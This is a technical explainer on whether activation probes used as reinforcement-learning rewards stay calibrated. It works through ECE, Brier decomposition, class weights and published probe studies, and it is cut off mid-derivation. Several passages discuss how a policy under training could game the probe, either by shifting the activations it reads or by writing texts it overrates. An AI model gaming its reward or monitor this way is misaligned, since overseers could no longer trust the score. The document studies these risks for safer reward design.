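# Calibration of probes used as training rewards, and how training can destroy it

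## Probes, rewards and what calibration means

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and predicts a label, such as whether a claim in the model's answer is false. It outputs a score between 0 and 1. Since 2025, researchers have used such scores as rewards. A language model writes many answers, a probe scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score looks like a probability, and much of the argument for using it as a reward depends on it being one. A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted label is correct. For example, if it gives 0.8 to a thousand corrections of factual errors, about eight hundred of them should be good. A probe that is calibrated when training starts may lose its calibration during training, because the language model keeps changing.

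### Activations and probes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in advance, but many concepts correspond to patterns in them, called features.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. Write $z$ for the activation vector at one layer. The probe has a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$, and it computes

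$$s = \sigma(w^\top z + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The sum inside the brackets, called the logit, can be any real number. The function $\sigma$ maps it to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) uses a probe of this form to predict whether a language model is about to correctly fill in a parameter of a tool call (a request to an outside program). The researchers fitted one probe per layer and kept the best one, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

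To fit a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, run the language model on them and store the activations. They then adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log s$ for each positive text and $-\log(1-s)$ for each negative one. The language model stays fixed. If the probe cannot distinguish between the texts in a large set, it must give them all the same score, and the average loss is lowest when that score equals the fraction of positives in the set. Ordinary probe training therefore already pushes scores towards true frequencies on the texts used for training.

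A passage has many tokens and a probe has to return one score, so something must combine the vectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the usual options from their work at Google DeepMind. A mean-pooled linear probe computes $w^\top x_j$ for every token $j$ and takes the average. An attention probe learns which tokens should count:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_h^\top y_j)\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q_h^\top y_j)}.$$

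Here $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after a small neural network has transformed it. The vector $q_h$ determines how much weight a token gets, $v_h$ determines what the token contributes, and the probe adds up $H$ such "heads" before applying the bias and $\sigma$. If a long paragraph contains one wrong date, averaging dilutes it, whereas an attention probe can put nearly all its weight on that date.

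Probes need little extra computation, since the monitored model already produces the activations. Kramár and colleagues put the running cost of their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of language-model classifiers with similar error rates. They also found that probes trained only on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. *Getting the Parameters Right* similarly reports that a probe's accuracy drops when the dataset, model or sampling temperature differs from the one it was fitted to. This fragility is a concern for probes used as rewards, because reinforcement learning shifts a model's texts away from those it produced at the start of training.

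### The case for feature rewards

Reinforcement learning has worked best where answers are easy to check. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run unit tests on code. There is no such easy check for the factual accuracy of long answers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) introduced reinforcement learning from feature rewards. The researchers had Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT answer questions about law, medicine, history and other fields. Each answer contained about 65 checkable claims. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked up each claim on the web twice, and the researchers kept a verdict only where both passes agreed. They did this for about five million claims.

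One can pay for that once. Paying for it at every step of a training run is another matter: the researchers estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000 as the source of reward for the first 300 steps, against about $3,800 for probes. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company where the work was done, puts it differently. The budget that covered some 360 steps with probes would have covered three to five with the judge. So the researchers bought the expensive labels in advance, trained probes to imitate them, and rewarded the policy with the probes' scores. A probe's score in this role is a feature reward. (The probes graded corrections and retractions of false claims, and the trained model, with probes also running at test time, hallucinated 58% less than the original.)

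Probes also save time on other tasks. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write exercises that another model, the solver, can solve only some of the time. For software bugs, a single attempt by the solver can take tens of minutes, and each bug needs several attempts. A probe replaced these attempts with one pass through a network. Labelling can also be inexpensive. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probe that supplied rewards for meeting written criteria needed 3,766 labels on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43 in total.

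Besides cost, there are two arguments for using probes as rewards. The first is that they can judge quality better than the model's own ratings. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 attempted corrections per error, and picking the best by probe score beat picking by Gemma's own ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 by nearly 15 percentage points. The probes read Gemma's activations, so the activations evidently contain some information about quality that Gemma's ratings don't reflect. Prasad and colleagues also argue that a conventional reward model, itself a large network, can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which go wrong on new text, and that a small probe on ready-made features has less room to do so. This is plausible, but their correction probe was small only in a relative sense, since it had 32 attention heads and was trained on 489,260 labelled corrections.

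### How a score becomes a reward

The model under training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. The aim is to raise the expected reward $r(y)$. Sampling a text is not a smooth operation that one can differentiate through, and policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

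which holds when $r$ depends only on the text. In practice one samples outputs, scores them, and shifts the weights so that each output becomes more likely in proportion to its reward.

Scores are never negative, so in this raw form every sampled output would get a push upwards, and the useful signal would lie in the differences between the pushes. The common remedy is to sample a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each:

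$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Each correction's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score. Suppose four corrections of the same false claim score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so the update makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Adding 0.05 to all four scores would not change the advantages. Prasad and colleagues used groups of 32.

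The probe's score is seldom used directly as the reward. Their setup gave zero reward to corrections that a separate check found too vague, clipped the remaining scores to between 0.1 and 0.95, and multiplied the scores for retractions, which are easier to learn than corrections and less useful, by 0.65. Wolf and colleagues used the logit as the reward instead of the probability because the logit has a wider range. So the reward may not be a true probability even when the score is.

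Most such runs also include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

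The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically a snapshot from just before reinforcement learning, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. Prasad and colleagues used a low value, $\beta = 0.02$. If the formula is applied literally, a gain of 0.1 in reward then offsets the penalty for making an output $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely as it is under the reference model. They also replaced the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so after step 192 of a 360-step run the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model. The penalty also does not depend on whether the text is true.

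### Calibration

Let $Y$ be 1 if the thing that the probe predicts is in fact so and 0 if it is not, and let $S$ be the score. The probe is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ that occurs.}$$

Because $Y$ is 0 or 1, the left side is the fraction of positives among outputs with score $s$. Two common summaries of how well scores match outcomes are the expected calibration error, which averages the mismatch over bins of the score, and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between score and outcome. What counts as "in fact so" depends on the judge. Prasad and colleagues mostly used Gemini, so their probes could be calibrated only to Gemini's verdicts.

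The expectation in the definition is taken over a population of texts, so a probe is calibrated only with respect to a population. For their coding and mathematics tasks, Wolf and colleagues trained probes on sets in which exactly half the exercises were of the wanted difficulty. Of the coding exercises that the untrained generator wrote, only 10.1% were of the wanted difficulty for the smaller of two solvers. If a probe is perfectly calibrated on the balanced set, and the balancing discarded unsuitable exercises at random, then a score of 0.5 corresponds to a frequency of about 10% among the exercises the generator actually writes. The probe gives each text the same score in both cases, but unsuitable exercises make up a larger share of the generator's output than of the balanced set.

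The founding paper uses "calibrated" loosely, in three senses. In the introduction, "well-calibrated" means that the confidence read from the features "correlates with ground-truth validity of the concept". A later caption uses the strict sense, in which a prediction of, say, 0.70 should go with roughly a 70% chance of the positive class. Elsewhere the paper calls the features "well calibrated to model beliefs", which is a third sense because a model's internal confidence can be high about something false.

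Correlation is a weaker condition than calibration. If a probe is calibrated, then $\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y) = \mathbb{E}[S\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]] - \mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}(S)$, so its scores must correlate with the truth if they vary at all. The converse is false, because halving every score of a calibrated probe leaves the correlation coefficient unchanged but gives a score of 0.4 to claims that are true 80% of the time.

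This distinction affects what one can conclude from a training run. Prasad and colleagues reason that if the features are well calibrated to the ground truth, rewarding outputs with favourable readings will produce a policy with the desired behaviour. Suppose the mean score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during a run. If the probe is calibrated in the strict sense, the share of good corrections has risen from 50% to 80%, but one can't infer those percentages from scores that are merely correlated with the truth. The inference also requires the probe to be calibrated on the texts the policy writes at the end of the run, and a test on held-out texts from the original model cannot establish that.

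Calibration also differs from ranking accuracy, which researchers usually report as AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Prasad and colleagues selected their probes mainly by AUROC. A probe can be calibrated without ranking well, and vice versa, as an example with ten claims, three of them false, will show.

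If 30% of claims are false, a probe that gives every claim a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, and it is useless as a reward because all scores in a group are equal, which makes every advantage zero. Wolf and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Accuracy and calibration on held-out examples were not enough to pick a good reward probe, because a probe can do well on both and still give nearly the same reward to everything the current policy writes. They added a check on the variance of the reward before training.

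Suppose a second probe gives 1 to the three false claims and 0 to the seven true ones, and we then halve its scores. The false claims now get 0.5 and the true ones still get 0. Every false claim still outranks every true one, so the AUROC is still 1, and no other measure that depends only on order can detect the halving either. But the probe is no longer calibrated, because all the claims scored 0.5 are false when only half should be. The mean score is 0.15 and the actual fraction of false claims is 0.3, so the calibration gap (mean score minus the actual fraction of positives) is −0.15.

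Something close to this second case occurs in real models. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports results for an old probe after reinforcement learning had changed the model. In one run, the probe's yes-or-no verdicts were right 50.8% of the time, about as good as a coin toss, while its AUROC was 0.916. The scores had largely kept their order but had shifted so far that the old cut-off no longer separated the two classes.

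### Frozen and current readings

The score depends on the network that processes the text as well as on the text itself. In a training run, there are two obvious choices for that network. In a frozen reading, a fixed copy of the original model processes what the policy wrote, and the probe takes that copy's activations. In a current reading, the probe takes the policy's own activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goodfire, also includes the option of a separate third model, which for present purposes behaves like a frozen copy.

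They make the difference visible in the gradient. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for the current reading of output $y$. The gradient of the expected score then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[s_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which changes which texts the model writes. The second part changes the activations for a given text, and so changes its score. With a frozen reading, the second part is zero because the copy's weights do not depend on $\theta$. With a current reading, one can leave it out by treating the score as a constant during the update, which is called detaching. Fel and colleagues point out that detaching is not the same as freezing. The policy's weights still change at every step, and the activations change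 with them, so the same sentence may score 0.6 at the start of a run and 0.8 at the end even though the updates did not optimize for that change.

Calibration can therefore fail in two ways, and the calibration gap splits accordingly. Let $s_0$ be the frozen reading and $s_t$ the current reading at step $t$, with the same probe weights in both, and take all averages over texts from the policy at step $t$:

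$$\mathbb{E}[s_t - Y] = \mathbb{E}[s_0 - Y] + \mathbb{E}[s_t - s_0].$$

The first term on the right is the error from new texts, and the second is the error from changes in the model's activations on those texts. For example, if a policy's corrections are good 60% of the time and their mean score is 0.75 with the frozen model's activations but 0.85 with the current model's, the gap of 0.25 consists of 0.15 from the texts and 0.10 from the shifted activations. If the terms have opposite signs, they can cancel and leave a gap near zero by luck.

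Papers use the word "frozen" for different things. The "frozen probe" in *Honesty Is a Race* has fixed weights but takes activations from the model being trained, so it gives a current reading. The reference model in the KL penalty is also frozen, but it supplies token probabilities rather than scores, and it need not be the copy that the probe runs on. Prasad and colleagues updated the reference model during the run but left the probe's copy unchanged.

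Like Wolf and colleagues, they computed the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The reward then depends only on the text, so the policy cannot raise it by shifting the activations that the probe reads. Goodfire concludes that the model learns to write tokens that score well and does not learn activations that "hack" the probe. This is right, but freezing removes only the second term of the gap. The first remains, because the policy can still learn to write texts that the frozen copy scores too highly. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in their run, but they allow that this could change with more optimisation.

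## Tests on held-out data before training

Before a training run, researchers can test a probe on labelled texts from the original model that they didn't use to train it. In published results, the average calibration error ranges from less than one percentage point to more than thirty, and a high AUROC is a poor guide to whether a probe is well calibrated.

### Measuring calibration

The usual starting point is a reliability diagram, which groups the labelled cases into bins by score and plots the fraction of positive cases in each bin against the bin's mean score. If the probe is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low.

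In the following invented example, a probe scores 200 corrections of false claims and a reliable checker decides which are good. For simplicity, all corrections in a bin have the same score.

| Score range | Cases | Score | Good corrections | Observed frequency | Score minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 60 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.30 | 0 |
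| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

These scores are too extreme. Corrections scored 0.9 are good only 70% of the time, and those scored 0.1 are good more than 10% of the time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n_m$ cases in bin $m$, mean score $\bar s_m$ and observed frequency $\bar y_m$,

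$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar s_m - \bar y_m\right|.$$

In this example, the expected calibration error is (60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.06. The calibration gap, which is the mean score minus the overall frequency, is only 0.40 − 0.37 = +0.03, because the error in the lowest bin has the opposite sign from the errors in the top three and partly cancels them.

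A probe's ECE depends on how its scores are binned. If we put all 200 cases into a single bin, the ECE falls to 0.03, the size of the gap. Merging bins can lower the ECE, because errors of opposite sign cancel, but it never raises it. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use bins of width 0.1 and warn that the result is sensitive to this choice. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of probes for true and false statements, sorts the scores and cuts them into ten bins with equal numbers of cases.

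Sample size matters even more. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would usually have an ECE above zero, because the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance. In a bin of $n_m$ cases with true frequency $p$, the average gap between the observed and true frequencies is about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$. For the five bins above, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.05, so a measured value of 0.06 is almost no evidence of miscalibration. With 20,000 cases, chance would give only about 0.005, and 0.06 would be clear evidence of miscalibration. The top bin is stronger evidence than the total ECE. If the true frequency there were 0.9, 14 or fewer good corrections out of 20 would occur by chance only about once in ninety tries, although checking five bins makes it more likely that at least one will look odd.

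Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To compute it, they sort the cases by score, keep a running total of outcome minus score, and take the difference between the total's highest and lowest values. They also weight each case by its score, so that errors among confident predictions count for more. This is sensible for a reward because training makes high-scoring outputs more common.

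The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the probe's score equals the true probability. If a case is positive with probability $p$ and the probe gives it score $s$, the expected squared error is $(s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, and only the first term depends on $s$. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), a paper on steering models towards correct answers, points out that the Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, while the ECE is not a proper scoring rule. For example, a probe that gives every text the base rate has an ECE of zero, even though it cannot distinguish positive texts from negative ones.

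The Brier score splits into three parts. When all scores within a bin are equal,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\bar s_m - \bar y_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\bar y_m - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, and zero is best. Resolution measures how far the bins' frequencies spread around the overall frequency $\bar y$, so it is high when the probe separates good cases from bad ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common positives are. In the example, reliability is 0.0068, resolution is 0.0359 and uncertainty is 0.2331, which gives a Brier score of 0.204. Perfect recalibration would lower it by only 0.0068. A Brier score alone is therefore weak evidence about calibration, and it can't be compared across tasks with different base rates. *Probing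 the Geometry of Truth* gives 0.25 as the chance level, which is the score of a probe that always outputs 0.5. If only 14.7% of cases are positive, a probe that always outputs 0.147 scores 0.125 without distinguishing between cases.

Calibration slope and intercept describe what kind of error the probe makes. They come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the probe's logit:

$$P(Y=1) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(s)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

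A calibrated probe has intercept $a = 0$ and slope $b = 1$. The example gives $a \approx -0.28$ and $b \approx 0.63$. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. The negative intercept means that a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true frequency below one half, here about 0.43. The fitted curve can also be used to correct the scores. This method, called Platt scaling, replaces each score with the right-hand side of the formula, which turns 0.9 into about 0.75 and 0.1 into about 0.16. As long as $b$ is positive, it preserves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any non-decreasing curve, but it needs more data.

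### What published tests found

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows that a probe can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Its probes predict whether a medical statement is correct. Across 16 combinations of language model and register (the style of language), they ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, but their mean ECE was 0.341. On the full held-out set, no combination was below 0.19. Platt scaling cut the mean to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on a small sample. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05, the conventional limit for calling a classifier well calibrated.

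Radharapu and colleagues at Meta found the reverse pattern in probes of language models acting as judges, which compare two answers and pick the better one. They trained a linear probe on each judge's activations to predict whether its verdict was right, using labels from about 10,200 human preferences and 12,700 benchmark pairs with a known correct answer. Unlike most probe builders, they minimised the Brier score directly. On held-out pairs from the same collections, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.093 for six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and as high as 0.171 for another judge, GPT-OSS-20B. But on JudgeBench, a separate collection of hard comparisons, the probes' AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.71. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had a fairly low ECE of 0.077 there, but an AUROC of 0.58. Its probabilities were roughly right on average, but it could barely distinguish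 right verdicts from wrong ones, which would make it a weak reward.

The results also show that calibration depends on the population, since it changed between the two tests even though the probes and judges stayed the same. On RewardBench, where judges are right more often, the probes' scores were too low, and their ECE ranged from 0.067 to 0.190 across the same six judges. The judges' own stated confidence is usually inflated, so it fit this easier set better. For one judge, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, against 0.190 for the probe.

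A probe can also have a low ECE because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1 and correct. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.000 and 0.010 on four kinds of text, in what the researchers call a small-scale analysis. The labels in this task are exact, because whoever assembles the data knows which texts a machine wrote. Mid-range scores would have added sampling noise of the kind computed above, so values this low suggest that there were very few of them. This is a strong result for a detector, but it is little evidence of whether a score of 0.6 would mean a 60% probability on a harder task, such as grading corrections.

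*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) treats calibration and ranking separately, which few studies do. The researchers trained probes on the activations of two GLM models answering forecasting questions, using 11,835 training examples (three attempts at each of 3,945 questions) and another 2,960 for the final test. They compared the probes with the confidence the models stated in words. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe improved both ranking and calibration. For GLM-4.7-Flash, they advise reading the result mainly as a gain in calibration. Because the three attempts at each question are not independent, the sampling error is larger than the number of examples implies.

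Scores can shift a long way without losing their order. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. They ran 1,200 trials with exact labels, half of them valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50.0%. Its margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, but the whole distribution sat 4.6 standard deviations too high. They then fitted a single new threshold, always on logical structures other than the ones they tested, and accuracy rose to 81.0% with the ranking unchanged.

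The margin comes from the model's output rather than a probe, but a probe's logit can drift in the same way, which is an intercept error. Villuri and colleagues also varied the question wording, answer labels and option order for five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy tended to fall as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking changed far less. So a change of phrasing can shift the intercept. Accuracy after recentring does not test the slope, though, so a model with 81.0% accuracy can still produce scores that are much too extreme.

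Prasad and colleagues say that their hallucination probes are well calibrated, "inline with recent work", and cite earlier papers on monitoring probes in support. But one of these, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), reports calibration problems. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, with labels from GPT-4o and about 6,500 test cases in six datasets. The probes ranked conversations well, with a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. But in a system that passes uncertain cases to a larger model, McKenzie and colleagues defined "uncertain" as close to the median score instead of close to 0.5, "due to imperfect probe calibration". Their reliability curves lie mostly above the diagonal, so the probes underestimate the stakes relative to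 GPT-4o, and calibration is poor on two of the datasets.

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes with cross-entropy but evaluated them by false-positive and false-negative rates at a threshold chosen on validation data. These rates measure the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions at that threshold. Like AUROC, they do not show whether the scores are calibrated probabilities.

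The hallucination probe that classifies claims as false or supported had an AUROC of 0.94. For calibration, Prasad and colleagues rely on reliability plots and give no ECE or Brier score, but their results allow a rough check of this probe. It flags a claim when its score is at least 0.7. In answers from the untrained model, it caught about 10.9 hallucinations and raised about 1.2 false alarms per answer, so roughly nine in ten flagged claims were false. If the probe is calibrated, that share must equal the mean score of the flagged claims, so it can't be below 0.7. The probe passes this check, but so would a probe whose scores were too low. This probe also only selects the claims that the model should revise, while two other probes, for corrections and retractions, supply the reward.

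Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report no calibration in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, where they trained probes to predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will solve a mathematics or coding problem. Their labels come from checked answers, with up to 50 attempts per problem, so the data were well suited to a reliability diagram. They evaluate the probes by AUROC and rank correlation, and argue that sending problems to the right model often requires only an ordering. These measures are reasonable for that purpose, but they aren't enough for a reward whose rising mean is supposed to show that the model is improving.

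### Class weights and balanced training sets

Some miscalibration comes from deliberate choices in training. When positives are rare, a common remedy is to multiply their loss by a weight $w$, so that the probe does not neglect them. Consider texts that the probe cannot tell apart, of which a fraction $p$ are positive. With cross-entropy, their average loss at score $s$ is

$$-\,w\,p\log s - (1-p)\log(1-s),$$

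and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \mathrm{logit}(s) = \mathrm{logit}(p) + \log w.$$

The weight shifts every logit by the same amount. The slope stays at 1 and the ranking does not change, so the shift does not affect AUROC.

Prasad and colleagues used such weights for both of their reward probes. Of the correction probe's training labels, 14.7% were positive, and the weight was 2. The retraction probe had 138,498 labels, 69.4% of them positive, and a weight of 0.5. (Both probes sort texts into several classes, but the formula still holds for the positive class.) If the correction probe could not distinguish between corrections at all, it would give each one a score of 25.6% instead of 14.7%. The retraction probe would give 53.1% instead of 69.4%. For probes that can distinguish, the distortion depends on the case:

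| True probability | Score with weight 2 | Score with weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The error is at most 0.17 and is zero at 0 and 1. The average error is therefore smaller for a probe that separates the classes well, and the mean score for corrections should lie between 14.7% and 25.6%.

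The paper describes no step that undoes this, and the clipping of scores in the reward procedure does not move a score of 0.67 back to 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with plots that show good calibration. The validation set held 24,563 labelled corrections, so sampling noise could not have hidden an error of 0.17 in the middle bins unless very few cases fell there, which is possible if most scores were near 0 or 1. The optimiser may also have stopped short of the minimum, or the plots may come from probes with other weights or from rescaled scores. The published description is not detailed enough to determine which, if any, of these explanations is correct.

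If the shift was present during training, it affected the reward. A retraction with a 70% chance of being right would score 0.54, which is multiplied by 0.65 for retractions to give a reward of 0.35. A correction gets the same reward with only a 21% chance of being right. Without the class weights, it would have needed about a 46% chance to match the retraction. These figures leave out a term that the researchers adjusted during the run to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40, which would have offset some of the difference. Among corrections, the weight exaggerates differences between bad ones and shrinks differences between good ones. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.09 to the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds less than 0.03.

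Balancing the training set has the same effect as a weight. If a fraction $\pi$ of the natural cases are positive and we discard negatives at random until the classes are equal, the effective weight on positives is $(1-\pi)/\pi$. In Wolf and colleagues' coding exercises, 10.1% had the desired difficulty, which gives a weight of 8.9, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true frequency of about 50%. This error doesn't show up on a balanced test set, because it has the same artificial base rate as the training set. McKenzie and colleagues balanced all their test sets. If 5% of real conversations were high-stakes, only 32% of those scored at 0.9 by a probe perfectly calibrated on those test sets would be high-stakes.

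The remedy is to subtract $\log w$ from the logit before applying $\sigma$. This requires knowing the true base rate, which changes during training as the policy improves.

McKenzie and colleagues also filtered their data in a way that a weight cannot describe. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, then removed texts rated 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o was unsure. This gave cleaner labels but removed the borderline cases from both training and testing. Such a test can't show whether a middling score is right for a borderline text, which is where a probability is most useful.

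### Calibration to the labeller

If the judge that supplies the labels is consistently wrong, a reliability diagram drawn with the same judge's labels can look perfect even though the probe's scores don't match the true outcomes.

Suppose, with invented error rates, that the judge approves 95% of good corrections and 5% of bad ones, whatever the probe's score. If a fraction $q$ of the corrections at score $s$ are good, the judge approves $0.95q + 0.05(1-q)$ of them. A probe calibrated to the judge has a score equal to this fraction, so $q = (s - 0.05)/0.90$. At a score of 0.8, the true frequency of good corrections is 0.83, so the error is small. When good corrections are rare, the relative error is larger, and many of even a fairly accurate judge's approvals are mistakes. Gemini approved 14.7% of all corrections for Prasad and colleagues. Under the error rates assumed here, that would mean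 only 10.8% of the corrections were good and about 30% of the approvals were mistakes.

Prasad and colleagues checked their labels by examining over 500 randomly chosen examples by hand and repeating the web searches. A sample of that size can measure an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, but they do not report how often they agreed with Gemini, and the sample covered both the labels on claims and the labels on corrections. Requiring two runs of Gemini to agree on a claim removes random errors but leaves any mistake that Gemini makes both times. They do not mention a second run for grading corrections.

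Villuri and colleagues warn that when researchers label answers with a heuristic instead of an exact check, the heuristic can create a signal that the probe detects even in tests on new kinds of problem. They also found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted the labels at least as well as probes did. A probe in that situation may have learned the patterns that the labelling rule produces, and it would still appear well calibrated against the same labels. Revealing this problem requires labels from a better source, at least for a sample.

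### Errors that cancel between groups

Ordinary calibration averages over everything with the same score, so errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose a probe gives 0.6 to 200 corrections and 120 of them are good, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. But 100 of the corrections name an exact date or figure, and only 40 of those are good, compared with 80 of the 100 vaguer ones. The score is 0.2 too high for the first group and 0.2 too low for the second. If the policy later writes only corrections of the first kind, their mean score stays at 0.6 while the share of good ones drops to 40%. A test of subgroup calibration, which requires scores to match frequencies within each group, would have revealed this risk before training.

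*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports the probe-score cut-off that best separates correct from incorrect statements in each register. For one language model, this cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, so the same score could indicate a correct statement in one register and an incorrect one in another.

For a reward, the most important groups are the sets of answers to the same prompt, because the advantage compares answers within each set. Suppose corrections of easy claims are good 80% of the time and corrections of hard claims 20% of the time, with equally many of each. A probe that detects only a claim's difficulty would give every correction of an easy claim 0.8 and every correction of a hard claim 0.2. It would be perfectly calibrated, even within each group, and have an AUROC of 0.80. But it would give all corrections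 of the same claim the same score, so every advantage would be zero.

The labelled data of Prasad and colleagues contain one attempted revision per false claim. Their held-out AUROC and reliability plots therefore compare corrections of different claims, whereas training compares 32 attempts to correct the same claim. When they picked the best of 256 attempts by probe score, they fixed 14% of the hallucinations that the detector had caught, compared with 6% when they picked by Gemma's own ratings. The probe can therefore rank attempts at the same claim to some extent, but this experiment does not test whether attempts with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

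## What theory says happens when a calibrated score is optimised

A calibrated score can stay calibrated when it is optimised. If training only makes high-scoring outputs more common and low-scoring ones rarer, a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance that the output is good. Calibration fails when training changes the proportion of good outputs at a given score. Training can also expose existing miscalibration by moving the policy towards rare outputs that the probe overrated.

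### When optimisation preserves calibration

Take a single prompt $x$ and a score $S(x,y)$ that stays fixed during training, such as a frozen reading. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the original policy, and assume that the probe is calibrated within this prompt, so that a fraction $s$ of the answers to $x$ with score $s$ are good. Now let the new policy multiply the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on its score:

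$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = g_x\big(S(x,y)\big)\,\pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Among outputs with score $s$, the fraction of good ones is then

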